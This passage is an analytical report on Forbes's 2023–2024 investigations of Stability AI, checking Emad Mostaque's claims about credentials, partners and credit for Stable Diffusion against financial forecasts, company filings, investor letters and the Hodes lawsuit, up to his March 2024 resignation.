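# Forbes's Reporting on Stability AI's Turmoil and Emad Mostaque's 2024 Exit

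## Stability AI, the Forbes reporters and the claims of June 2023

Stability AI is a London artificial intelligence company best known for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released in August 2022 with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that anyone could run it on their own computer. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded the company with Cyrus Hodes in 2019 and ran it as chief executive. In October 2022 the company announced that it had raised $101 million, and press reports put its valuation at about $1 billion. In June 2023, Forbes published an investigation that accused Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials, his partnerships and his part in making Stable Diffusion. He denied it and stayed until March 2024, when he resigned after what Fortune (2024) described as quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff. Forbes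 then published a long account of how the company had run out of money. The 2023 allegations can now be checked against that account and against documents and letters that other outlets obtained.

### From a Covid-19 data hub to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's early work was on Covid-19 rather than images. Mostaque and Hodes wanted to build a data hub that international agencies and governments would use to make decisions about the pandemic. It opened in July 2020 with a virtual event at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to Turing Post, an AI newsletter, the speakers included representatives of UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the World Bank. *Co-founder of Stability AI, worth billions, says he was tricked* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that the project later collapsed. Mostaque went on to name the agencies in his pitches to investors.

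The image model began in universities. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind it. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation. The paper's five authors were affiliated with LMU Munich, Heidelberg University and Runway, a New York company, and none listed Stability AI as an affiliation. Björn Ommer, a professor at LMU, led the research group.

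Two months before the Forbes investigation, Albergotti (2023) reported in *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash*, for the news site Semafor, that the researchers already had early versions of the model when Mostaque approached them and offered to fund their open-source models and doctoral research. The company's main contribution was compute, the processing power used to train a model, which is mostly rented from cloud companies. Its cluster had 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and training the released model on it took about a month. People familiar with the matter told Albergotti that Stability had committed $75 million to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and that Mostaque had guaranteed the sum with his personal wealth.

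### The seed round and the investors' checks

A seed round is a startup's first large sale of shares. Stability's came together very quickly. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reconstructed it for Fortune from 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. Coatue, a New York hedge fund that also backs startups, first wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the model's beta launch in early August 2022. Within another ten days, he told someone close to him that he had a term sheet, an investor's proposed terms for a deal. In September, Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners then joined as co-lead, and by the time the deal closed on 19 September, the total had reached $101 million and the valuation had doubled. Only weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued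 the company at $100 million. The median seed-stage valuation is $12 million, according to the data firm PitchBook.

Stability AI did not publish its $1 billion valuation. Its funding release of 17 October 2022 listed only the sum raised and the lead investors (Stability AI, 2022). Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Raises Seed Round at $1 Billion Value* (2022) attributed the valuation to a person familiar with the deal.

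The investors had more than a month overall for due diligence before they paid. Two people familiar with the matter told Mathews and Garfinkle that the investors reviewed the revenue figures and a shared document of company data, talked to customers, read the compute contract with Amazon and ran a background check on Mostaque. They said the investors' own data scientists also replicated some of the numbers.

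This list covers some of the later allegations much better than others. An investor who had read the Amazon contract could tell what kind of deal it was. A background check might or might not extend to an Oxford degree. But the list includes no call to the World Bank or to Midjourney, a rival maker of image generators, and Mostaque's pitch decks made claims about both. When the 2023 investigation came out, Clark (2023), in *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability*, tried to find out how the investors had settled on their valuation. One repeatedly reminded her that they were just a "minority investor" with no seat on the board.

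### The reporters and their evidence

Forbes reporters Kenrick Cai and Iain Martin wrote the article of 4 June 2023 (the "2023 investigation"). In his posts, Cai credited Martin and himself with that article and with the scoop of 22 March 2024 on Mostaque's resignation. Martin's byline is on the article of 20 March 2024 about the departure of key researchers. OSNews quoted the long article of 29 March 2024 (the "March 2024 account") and credited it to both men. Their colleague Sarah Emerson publicly praised the 2023 investigation and named the two as its authors. A search found no article on Stability AI under her own byline.

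Cai and Martin drew on interviews with more than 30 people and on pitch decks and other documents. A pitch deck is direct evidence of what Mostaque told investors, and a named professor or founder can contradict it on the record. Former employees' accounts of unpaid bills are harder for outsiders to check without the bills themselves.

Two reports published before Forbes's also said that Mostaque overstated things. Woo and Victor (2022) reported in The Information that autumn that he had annoyed other AI startups with his description of Stability's role in developing a prominent image model. Two people with knowledge of his comments also told them that he had said to investors that he wanted to raise a further $1 billion. Mostaque replied by email that he was "not raising" and did not answer the questions about those comments. The next April, a former employee gave Albergotti a similar account,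 saying that Mostaque had told staff soon after the seed round that he planned to raise another $1 billion. People familiar with the fundraising said the company was seeking far less. The two reports may share some anonymous sources, so they can't be treated as fully independent.

Mostaque answered Forbes's 2023 investigation on his blog the same day and also gave an interview to VentureBeat. *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), from the photography news site PetaPixel, paired most of the allegations with the replies in his blog post.

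Some of the allegations concern facts already settled by 2022, such as which degree Mostaque held or which organisations had agreed to work with him, and later events at the company could not change those facts. The others concern bills, wages and the handling of company money, and new evidence about these emerged over the following months.

### Degree, credit and partners

Mostaque had said that he held a bachelor's and a master's degree from Oxford. Forbes reported that he had no master's and was applying for the "Oxford MA", which the university grants to its graduates without further coursework. Mostaque replied that he "technically" had neither a BA nor an MA because he had not attended his graduation ceremony, and that he had now paid £60 to receive both by post. His reply concedes more than Forbes had reported, but it also makes the matter look small, since nobody in this exchange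 disputed that he had studied at Oxford and the MA takes no extra study. He had still claimed a qualification before he had it, and many readers outside Britain would take it for a postgraduate degree.

The most serious claim about the past concerned credit for Stable Diffusion, because the company's valuation rested on the model. Ommer told Forbes that Stability, as far as he knew, "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and had joined in later. He added that a company with a big press department can "rebrand history". Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator on the first release, alongside Ommer's group and Runway.

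Some of the company's own publications support one man, and some support the other. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022, Stability AI wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU had led the work, and it traced the model to their earlier research on latent diffusion. Two months later, in a funding release sent to the business press, it called itself "the company behind Stable Diffusion" and named neither LMU nor Runway. The only hint that others had been involved was a general reference to developer communities in a quotation from an investor. That November, the introduction to Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, an interview for machine-learning engineers, used the same phrase but also described Stability as a "community catalyst and compute provider". In *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* (2023), Stability AI again shared the credit, writing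 that it had "co-released" the model with researchers from LMU and Runway.

The quarrel arose partly because "Stable Diffusion" can mean the method or the trained model. Ommer's remark fits the method, which his group and Runway devised without Stability. It doesn't fit the trained model that the public downloaded, and Ommer had acknowledged Stability's contribution to that model before the dispute. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credited his group with the algorithm and recorded that the training took place on Stability's servers. Ommer said there that the additional computing power and extra training examples had turned "our AI model" into one of the most powerful of its kind. Stability therefore had a real share in the product but very little in the invention. Given the launch post, the charge that Mostaque hid the researchers is too strong, but the October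 release supports the charge that the company stopped naming them when it talked about money.

According to PetaPixel's summary, Forbes reported that Mostaque had talked up an ordinary transaction with Amazon and had claimed an 80 percent discount from AWS, while a Stability spokesperson said that the company had no special deal. Mostaque replied that the two companies had a "strategic business alliance", under which AWS had built a rare dedicated cluster to Stability's requirements and completed it in August 2022. *Stability AI selects AWS* (Alsop, 2022) gives this some support. It reported in December 2022 that Stability had chosen AWS as its preferred cloud provider and that the two would work together to make Stability's models available to students, researchers and companies. But a customer can name a preferred supplier without getting anything unusual in return, and this announcement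 came after the seed round had closed. The cluster did exist, but Mostaque's own spokesperson undercut the discount claim, and his quoted reply does not defend it.

Mostaque's pitches to investors listed UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the OECD as partners. Three of the four told Forbes that they had no record of any partnership. UNESCO said that its association with the company went no further than the Covid-19 data initiative, long before Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel found no response to this point in Mostaque's blog post, but another summary of the post has him saying that he had partnered with these organisations on the Covid-19 project. Most of the names came from the Stanford launch event, but speaking at an event does not make an organisation a partner, and by 2022 the project was unrelated to what the company was asking investors to buy.

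The pitch decks placed Midjourney in Stability's "ecosystem" and contained claims that Stability had "co-created" it and had "organized" its user community. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, told Forbes that Mostaque had made a "very small" financial donation and nothing more. Mostaque replied that the companies had been "in discussions to co-create this and other products" in the summer of 2022, that Stability then decided to build its own, and that the decks had always listed Midjourney as an independent organisation. Even if accurate, his account describes only talks about joint work, which does not support the claim that Stability had "co-created" Midjourney. Of all the partnership claims, this is the one that the supposed partner contradicted most directly.

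### Bills, wages and the founder's household

Three former employees told Forbes that AWS had threatened to cut off Stability's access to its chips over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque did not deny that Stability had fallen behind on payments. He called the delays "payment timing issues" that came with growth and the handling of credits, and wrote that all of them "were resolved by August".

Later reporting supports the existence of an AWS payment backlog but casts doubt on the date. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company had lived "hand-to-mouth" before the seed round and paid off what it owed AWS only when Coatue and Lightspeed stepped in, in a deal that closed on 19 September 2022. Albergotti added that a massive AWS bill came due just after the round closed. The difference of a few weeks matters more because Stability was behind with Amazon again by the autumn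 of 2023, although Mostaque presented the earlier backlog as a single episode in a young company's life.

The 2023 investigation also alleged that the company had paid wages late. This claim can also be checked, since late pay would show up in bank records and many employees would remember it. A company with plenty of cash has no reason to pay late.

The allegation that money had moved between the company and the founder's household is more delicate. Mostaque's wife, Zehra Qureshi, was head of communications, helped to shape marketing and hiring, and sat on the board until shortly before the Forbes article appeared. When a couple has funded a company themselves, payments in both directions can be proper, since a founder may lend the business money and later take it back. Whether they were proper here depends on what the payments were for and whether anyone outside the family approved them.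 Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle in 2024 that the board, which for part of that time included him and his wife, had always approved "all related party transactions, payments, and bonuses".

Hodes made further accusations in a suit filed in a US federal court on 13 July 2023, five weeks after the 2023 investigation. He said that Mostaque had bought his 15 percent stake for $100, in two sales in 2021 and 2022, by persuading him the company was worthless and hiding its work on what became Stable Diffusion. He also accused Mostaque of spending company money on personal expenses, including the rent of a London flat. Hodes had an interest in the outcome because he wanted the shares back. A company spokesperson told Albergotti that the suit was "without merit" and that Stability would defend itself aggressively.

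## What the company's financial documents showed

Mostaque had said that Stability AI's late payments to Amazon "were resolved by August" 2022. An internal financial forecast dated October 2023 listed new unpaid bills from Amazon and two other cloud companies. Forbes saw the forecast and used it in its March 2024 article.

### The October 2023 forecast

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* reports, citing Forbes, that management expected costs of $153 million and revenue of $11 million in 2023. Compute accounted for $99 million of the costs. The Decoder labels the other $54 million as personnel costs, but since that was all the remaining spending, it presumably also covered rent, lawyers and other operating costs. Cash had fallen below $4 million.

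Revenue therefore covered about 7 percent of costs. Spread evenly over the year, $153 million comes to about $419,000 a day, so $4 million would have covered nine and a half days. The company could last longer because customers were still paying and it could delay payments to suppliers. Even with free compute, it would still have lost money, since revenue was only a fifth of the remaining $54 million in costs.

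The low cash balance is roughly consistent with the other figures. At a shortfall of $142 million a year, the $101 million from the seed round would last eight and a half months, and the forecast dates from about a year after the round closed. Albergotti had reported in April 2023 that the company had spent a significant part of the money.

By October, three quarters of 2023 had passed, so the people who prepared the forecast could have known most of the year's costs. Their figures for 2023 are therefore more reliable than the word "forecast" suggests, and much more reliable than their figures for 2024. The document is also good evidence of what managers knew and intended at the time, but it cannot show how the year ended, and outsiders saw only the figures that Forbes published.

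The company's own numbers may also be unreliable. Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed documents in which Lightspeed told Stability's leadership that it was surprised by the cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. But managers are more likely to overstate revenue than to invent debts, so the overdue debts in the forecast are more credible than its sales targets.

### Unpaid cloud bills

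Stability's largest expense was renting chips from AWS. Mostaque often called the cluster one of the world's ten largest supercomputers. According to the Forbes passage quoted by OSNews, the forecast showed that the company was "underpaying AWS bills for July" by $1 million and "not planning to pay ..." for its $7 million August bill. Stability also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. All three suppliers declined to comment to Forbes.

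These debts added up to $9.6 million, more than twice the cash in the bank. Amazon's bills for September and October were still to come, and if each matched August's, the total would reach $23.6 million.

The August entry is stronger evidence than anything else in the forecast because it records a decision. Managers knew how much was due and when, and they planned not to pay on time. It is unclear whether Stability later paid any of these debts. After the March 2024 account appeared, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote that nobody knew how much the company still owed.

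### Reselling rented compute

Management planned to raise money by renting out chips the company was itself renting. According to Data Center Dynamics, the October document projected $139 million from this business in 2024, about 98 percent of the company's revenue. Stability described it to investors as "managed services", which normally means the seller also runs and maintains the machines for the customer. One employee told Forbes "there wasn't any management happening". Another said the internal line was "we are not reselling compute".

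Stability also considered charging the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to use Nvidia A100 chips that Stability leased through CoreWeave. It is unclear whether Stability's contract with Amazon allowed it to resell the use of Amazon's chips in the same way.

If $139 million was 98 percent of revenue, the total was about $142 million, and everything else Stability sold would bring in only about $3 million. That is less than a third of the $11 million it expected for all of 2023. Managers may have expected sales of the company's own products to shrink, they may have moved some existing income under the managed-services heading, or the 2023 figure may already have included some resale. In each case, nearly all the planned growth came from renting out chips, which suggests that managers saw little prospect of supporting the company with its own models.

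Stability AI's models were popular, but people could download them for free. Mostaque cited "hundreds of millions of downloads" in his response to the Forbes account. The Decoder also reports him as saying that the company did not focus on revenue until late 2023.

The $139 million target for reselling compute was ambitious, even considered as a separate business. It was $40 million more than Stability expected to spend on compute in 2023, so reselling every chip-hour at cost would have missed the target and left its researchers with no chips for training. To reach the target, the company had to rent far more chips or charge a large markup. A markup was conceivable while AI chips were scarce, but customers could also rent directly from the cloud companies. Most of the revenue would then have gone to pay for the chips.

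### Bloomberg's figures

In the Bloomberg article *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, Bergen and Metz (2023) reported that Stability was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll in October 2023, according to two people familiar with the matter. That is less than the forecast, which works out at $12.75 million a month.

Unpaid bills could explain the gap of $4.75 million a month if Bloomberg's sources counted only money paid out, while the forecast counted costs as the company incurred them. If the $9.6 million of arrears built up over July and August, they come to $4.8 million a month. The close match is partly luck, since the Google and CoreWeave debts have no dates and the forecast gives only a yearly total, but the arrears are about the right size. Wages and other operating costs took about $4.5 million a month, which would leave $3.5 million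 of Bloomberg's $8 million for compute that cost $8.25 million. Spending may also have varied over the year, and the sources may have described a cheaper month.

The revenue figures are easier to reconcile. On 27 November 2023, Mostaque wrote on X that the company had made $1.2 million in August and was on track to make $3 million in November from software and services. The post later disappeared, and a company spokesperson declined to comment. Revenue of $11 million a year averages $0.9 million a month, which is consistent with growth over the year to roughly the levels he gave. Even $3 million would have covered less than 40 percent of the monthly spending that Bloomberg reported.

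### Intel's convertible note

Intel invested in October 2023 through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Bergen and Metz reported that the investment was just under $50 million. Data Center Dynamics, citing Forbes, reported that Intel had invested only $20 million of that sum. Both reports could be accurate if Intel had agreed to the full amount and was paying it in stages.

Two people familiar with the deal told Bergen and Metz that Intel's investment was partly contingent on Stability using Intel processors over the following months. In September, Intel had called the company the "anchor customer" for a new AI supercomputer. Stability's spokesperson replied that the capital it "has received is not contingent on any specific hardware or cloud service". That statement covers money already received, so it would still be true if Intel had attached conditions to a later payment.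 Intel declined to comment.

The difference mattered because the company was short of cash. At $8 million a month, $50 million would last about six months and $20 million about two and a half. The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* adds that Intel provided most of the $20 million as computing power, which Stability could not use to pay salaries or its old Amazon bills. The server maker Supermicro also invested around the end of 2023, according to Mathews and Garfinkle, who give no amount.

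### The first months of 2024

In *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* (Reuters, 15 May 2024), Khushi relayed further figures from The Information. Stability had revenue of less than $5 million in the first quarter and lost more than $30 million. It also owed close to $100 million in bills to cloud providers and others.

The revenue and the loss imply costs of around $35 million for the quarter, or nearly $12 million a month. That is close to the $12.75 million in the October forecast and suggests the company had cut costs little by the time Mostaque left in March. Revenue averaged less than $1.7 million a month, so Stability either missed the $3 million Mostaque had announced for November or did not sustain it.

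The October arrears explain only part of the $100 million. Even if Stability had paid nothing for compute from September through April, at an average of $8.25 million a month, it would have owed about $76 million, including the $9.6 million already outstanding. The Decoder attributes the whole $100 million to cloud providers, but Reuters' wording, "cloud computing providers and others", is more consistent with this estimate. The October list may also have been incomplete.

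Forbes also cited a forecast from February 2024, with revenue of $5.4 million and costs of $8 million. The Decoder doesn't say what period the figures cover. *Instability at Stability AI*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, treats both as monthly, which would mean the company was recovering quickly, but Stability cannot have made $5.4 million in February alone because it took in less than $5 million in the whole first quarter.

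The revenue figure is plausible for a quarter, but $8 million in costs is too low, at less than 25% of what The Information's figures imply for those three months. It is also too low for a full year at a company with well over a hundred staff. The costs were probably monthly, in line with Bloomberg's figure. If so, the revenue was either a monthly target that the company missed badly or a figure for some longer period. Until the period is clear, the February forecast is not evidence of a recovery.

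### The accounts at Companies House

British companies must file accounts with a public register, Companies House. Companies House's *STABILITY AI LTD* shows that the company filed accounts made up to 31 December 2023. These cover only nine months because, according to the filing list in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a profile on a company-data site, the previous accounts ran to 31 March 2023 and the company later moved its year-end to December. It filed the accounts to March 2023 only in September 2024, and those to December 2023 in December 2024. When Forbes published its March 2024 article, the register therefore held no accounts for any period after the seed round.

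Stability filed both sets of accounts under a category for small companies that are exempt from audit. Such companies can leave the profit and loss account out of the public version, and Endole shows no turnover for 2023. Readers can therefore check the forecast's cash figure against the balance sheet, but not its revenue or costs.

Endole's figures for 2024 and the year-on-year changes it lists imply that the company had £3.29 million (about $4.2 million) in cash at the end of 2023. That was close to the October figure of under $4 million, so whatever cash Intel had paid by then had not rebuilt the reserve. *STABILITY AI LTD*, a page on the data site CompTrack, gives the same cash figure, but the two sites probably copy the same public data, so their agreement adds little. The CompTrack page also has a table of revenue and profit that looks like placeholder data, since it lists 1,247 employees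 while the page elsewhere lists 45.

CompTrack also lists a £27.15 million fall in cash over the nine months, which would have left the company with about £30.4 million ($38 million) at the end of March 2023. That is consistent with Albergotti's report from the following month.

Stability's cash fell by about $34 million between April and December, which allows a rough check on Bloomberg's spending figure. Adding the whole year's forecast revenue and $20 million from Intel, and treating both as cash, gives total spending of $65 million, or about $7 million a month, excluding Supermicro's investment. That is much closer to Bloomberg's $8 million than to the forecast's $12.75 million, which would make sense if Stability was leaving a large share of its bills unpaid.

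The accounts may not cover the whole business. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024) reported from UK filings that Mostaque had owned at least 75 percent of the shares until October 2024, which suggests that the London company was the group's parent in 2023. But Endole lists group accounts only for 2024, and its figures imply 45 employees in 2023, whereas Stability said in October 2023 that it had nearly 200 worldwide, according to Khushi. Companies abroad may have paid some of the wages, and perhaps held some of the cash and debts.

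At the end of 2023, six months before creditors cancelled debts, the London company owed £55.87 million (about $71 million). Its assets had a book value of about £12.3 million, or about 22 percent of what it owed, leaving net liabilities of £43.61 million.

The liabilities at the end of 2023 may have included more than unpaid bills, because a convertible note normally counts as debt until it turns into shares. Going by CompTrack's figures, total liabilities fell from about £85.5 million in March 2023, over the same months in which Stability stopped paying Amazon in full. The company may have recorded some of its investors' money as debt at first, since the $101 million seed round was worth about £82 million at the March exchange rate, close to that total. The year-end total therefore does not show how much Stability owed Amazon.

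## What insiders and letters showed about staff, investors and the resignation

While Stability AI was falling behind on its cloud bills, it was also losing senior staff and the trust of its two main investors. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and correspondence. In *Inside Stability AI's bad breakup with key investors*, Garfinkle (2024) described the 20 people she and Mathews interviewed as Stability investors, former employees of Stability and Coatue, and founders Coatue had backed. Few were neutral, since the employees had left and the investors had money at stake. But the reporters could compare what they heard with letters and company records, and Mostaque answered some questions by email.

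### Who left and why

Four vice-presidents left in the year before Mostaque resigned. SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) lists them as Joe Penna (applied machine learning), Patrick Hebron (research and development), Scott Draves (engineering) and Christian Cantrell (product). David Ha, the chief researcher, also left, and a chief technology officer and the general counsel reportedly did too.

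Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that a disorganised culture under Mostaque had driven several senior people away soon after they joined. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was "literally no structure in place", and that people in the London office might work on a marketing strategy one day and something completely different the next. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for such a company to have a defined business strategy so early. He also blamed a "clash of cultures" and his own poor choice of some leaders, whom he didn't name but said the company had fired. If so, some of the departures were dismissals, and counting them all would overstate how many people quit in protest.

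Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, left for a different reason. In his November 2023 resignation statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted works is "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission. One test of fair use is the effect on the market for the original, and he argued that generative models can produce works that compete with those they copied. He added that he thought the practice was wrong regardless of the law. His objection was to a policy that many AI companies shared and has no bearing on how well Mostaque ran the company, though news reports often listed him with the other departing executives.

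The last and most damaging departures were those of Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, who had written the latent diffusion paper with two others. Stability hired them after its publication, and they had recently helped develop Stable Diffusion 3, unveiled in February 2024. The Decoder, summarising Forbes, wrote that executives and the core Stable Diffusion team had resigned in frustration. This rests on Forbes's interviews rather than on any public statement by the three, so their individual motives are less certain than Newton-Rex's. The damage to Stability is clearer. Its current models were free to download, so any potential buyer would have wanted the people who could build the next one.

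### Coatue and Lightspeed turn against Mostaque

Sri Viswanath, a partner at Coatue, joined Stability's board after the seed round and helped hire its vice-president of engineering and head of personnel. In October 2022 he wrote on LinkedIn that his firm believed in Mostaque's vision. His colleague David Cahn, who got on well with Mostaque, was soon helping with strategy and daily operations. Cahn left Coatue for Sequoia, another venture capital firm, at the end of January 2023. By then, Viswanath had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person familiar with the matter.

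This was four months before the 2023 investigation, so Forbes did not create Coatue's doubts, but the date depends on one anonymous source. Viswanath did not respond to Fortune, which could not confirm what had caused his misgivings. Two other recollections give the date some support. A former employee said that Coatue asked for a road map of products and dates around this time, received it, and never mentioned it again. In December 2022, Mostaque briefly disappeared, leaving employees to deal with investors who wanted to speak to him. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he took a few days "off the grid" each quarter to reset.

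According to another person, Coatue nevertheless kept promoting Stability and helping it recruit until a few days before the Forbes article. That is compatible with Viswanath's private view, because Stability needed new money and an investor who wanted a different chief executive still had reason to praise the company to outsiders.

The investors asked Mostaque to raise that money. Bloomberg reported a hoped-for valuation of about $4 billion, although Mostaque disputed that there had been formal valuation talks. Stability met the investment firms Altimeter, Redpoint and Maverick Ventures, and the computer maker Dell was interested at one point, but the large round never happened. One former employee partly blamed Mostaque, saying that when asked about the data room, the confidential documents that prospective investors examine, he would say it was two weeks away, but it did not appear. Mostaque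 said that existing and strategic investors got access if they asked, but that other potential investors who had signed confidentiality agreements did not, because no formal fundraising process had begun.

Relations worsened after the Forbes article appeared in June 2023. One investor said Mostaque distanced himself and "we sort of started to speak less". A former employee said the board had "absolutely" played a part in the recent departure of Mostaque's wife, Zehra Qureshi, as a director. Mostaque denied this. Lightspeed's complaint about inconsistent cash figures is better evidence of the breakdown than these recollections, because Mathews and Garfinkle saw it in documents.

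Both firms gave up their board roles that autumn. Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed had been a non-voting board observer, and Bloomberg attributed his exit to differences over the company's direction. Coatue gave up its seat on 5 October because Intel's investment had created a conflict of interest, a person familiar with the matter told Mathews and Garfinkle. Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival chipmaker AMD, according to Bergen and Metz.

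### Coatue's letter and the search for a buyer

On 24 October 2023, less than three weeks after giving up its seat, Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership, calling on Mostaque to resign and on the company to enter sale negotiations. According to Bergen and Metz's sources, the letter said his leadership had caused several senior managers to leave and had put the company in a tenuous financial position. Bloomberg reported the letter first and Fortune confirmed it independently, so there is little doubt about what Coatue wanted. The letter is weaker evidence against Mostaque because Coatue had an investment to rescue, but company forecasts from the same month support its claim about the company's finances.

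Coatue also asked what the company had paid Mostaque, Qureshi and two other executives, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge, and wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses and payments. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments, but after Viswanath left, he, O'Donoghue and Trowbridge held three of the four board seats. The only non-executive director was Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor.

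A Stability spokesperson told Bergen and Metz that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental to Stability’s success" and that recent investment showed investors' confidence. Joseph Jacks, another Stability investor, wrote to Fortune that Mostaque was "a visionary and the boss" and had "shitty investors who tried to kick him out of his own company", referring to Coatue and Lightspeed. Unlike most of Mostaque's critics, Jacks let himself be named, but he was discussing who had the right to run the company and did not address the complaints about cash or staff.

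Several people told Bloomberg that Stability had looked for a buyer. They said it approached Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, which declined to talk, and Jasper, which makes marketing software. Stability's spokesperson said that several parties had shown interest but "we are not trying to sell the company". The two accounts conflict on who approached whom. The account from Bloomberg's sources is more convincing because they named the companies and agreed on the general picture, although Cohere and Jasper declined to comment.

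According to The Decoder's summary, Forbes also reported that Mostaque resisted his investors' demand for a sale. He also held talks with Nvidia, but they reportedly broke down quickly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked tough questions. A person with direct knowledge told Mathews and Garfinkle that the founders of Stability AI and Hugging Face had held talks too. Hugging Face hosts open AI models and had also received money from Coatue. Those talks produced no deal either. Mostaque may have been willing to hear offers while refusing the kind of sale that Coatue wanted.

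### Why the investors could not remove him

Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he held a majority of the voting power and that no mechanism existed to remove him. Under British company law, shareholders can dismiss a director by a simple majority of votes, so a mechanism did exist, but Mostaque controlled it. Coatue had given up its only board vote before it sent the letter, and it could not have outvoted the other directors even with that seat.

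The British filings that Bloomberg Law reported support Mostaque, showing that he kept his stake of at least 75 percent after he resigned. Endole dates the end of his control to 28 October 2024. His ownership is the best-documented part of the dispute and does not depend on anyone's recollection.

Mostaque's stake was so large partly because he had bought out his co-founder. Hodes (2023), in *Complaint*, said the founders originally split the company 70 percent to Mostaque and 15 percent each to himself and a third founder, so Mostaque would have held 85 percent with Hodes's shares. If the seed investors received new shares for about a tenth of the company, in line with its valuation, Mostaque's holding would have fallen to roughly 76 percent, or about 63 percent without Hodes's shares. This estimate leaves out shares issued to smaller investors and staff, but it suggests that Mostaque would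 have kept his majority even if he had never bought the disputed stake.

### The Hodes lawsuit

Hodes asked to leave the company in July 2021, when its Covid-19 project was failing. He sold Mostaque 800,000 shares for $80 that October and his other 200,000 in May 2022, at the price he had originally paid. He argued that Mostaque had concealed the move into image generation and the search for venture capital, and that knowing about them would have changed his mind.

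On the first point, Hodes cited dated messages. He alleged that three days before the October 2021 sale, Mostaque wrote to him that he was turning the company fully towards climate work. A month earlier, Mostaque had posted an AI-generated landscape on Twitter and mentioned new models. In later podcasts, Mostaque said he had begun work on an image generator around the end of 2020. None of this proves that Stability had a valuable product at the time of the sale, ten months before Stable Diffusion came out. Hodes also claimed, but only "on information and belief", that the company had acquired special AI processors in June 2021 for image generation rather than climate research. Plaintiffs use that legal phrase for something they believe but do not know at first hand.

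The claim about venture capital fits less well with other evidence. Hodes alleged that in May 2022 Mostaque was negotiating with firms that wanted to invest at a $1 billion valuation. Fortune reported that Coatue first wrote to Mostaque in August and agreed to a deal in September that valued the company at $500 million. Mostaque may have been talking to other firms in May, but the $1 billion figure seems to reflect hindsight.

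Hodes also alleged that Stability could not pay its suppliers and employees in mid-2021, although he had helped it get about $500,000. Forbes's sources made similar claims about late wages and bills. His allegation would be stronger evidence if he had put it on record before the Forbes article rather than five weeks after it.

Mostaque and the company disputed the allegations. In October 2023, according to Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*, Stability asked the federal court in California to dismiss the case, arguing that Hodes "suffers from a clear case of seller's remorse". Hodes then pursued his claims in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. He filed a brief there on 19 April 2024, four weeks after Mostaque resigned, according to Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al*. A search found no judgment or settlement in either court, so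 it is unclear how the dispute ended, and the fraud allegations remain unproven.

Vice's *Stability AI Co-Founder Sued CEO for 10 Percent of the Company* reports that another early colleague, the computational biologist Tayab Waseem, sued on 18 May 2023 for a 10 percent stake that he said Stability had promised him. He dropped the suit the same day, and it adds little to Hodes's case.

### The resignation, 20 to 23 March 2024

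Mostaque reportedly told staff about the researchers' exit at an all-hands meeting the week before Forbes published the news, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI loses key researchers and adds new API services*. Forbes and the European technology site Sifted both reported it on Wednesday 20 March. The company confirmed only one of the three departures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024), published the same day.

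On Friday 22 March, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked on Twitter whether his company should acquire Stability and release Stable Diffusion 3 as open source. Cai and Martin broke the news of Mostaque's resignation the same day. Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* that Stability confirmed the resignation in a blog post late on Friday. Mathews and Garfinkle date it to Saturday 23 March, probably because late Friday evening in the United States was already Saturday in London.

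In its post, Stability AI announced that Mostaque had left his job and the board "to pursue decentralized AI". The board appointed the chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, as interim co-chief executives and began looking for a permanent chief executive. O'Shaughnessy, now the board's chairman, thanked Mostaque for his leadership. Neither he nor Mostaque mentioned investors or money in the post.

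On X, Mostaque wrote that the concentration of power in AI was "bad for us all" and that he had decided to step down to fix this "at Stability & elsewhere". When Bloomberg asked him about the resignation, he joked that he had "returned to being a secret agent". The year before, several people had told Bloomberg's reporters that he claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government.

### Pushed out or leaving by choice

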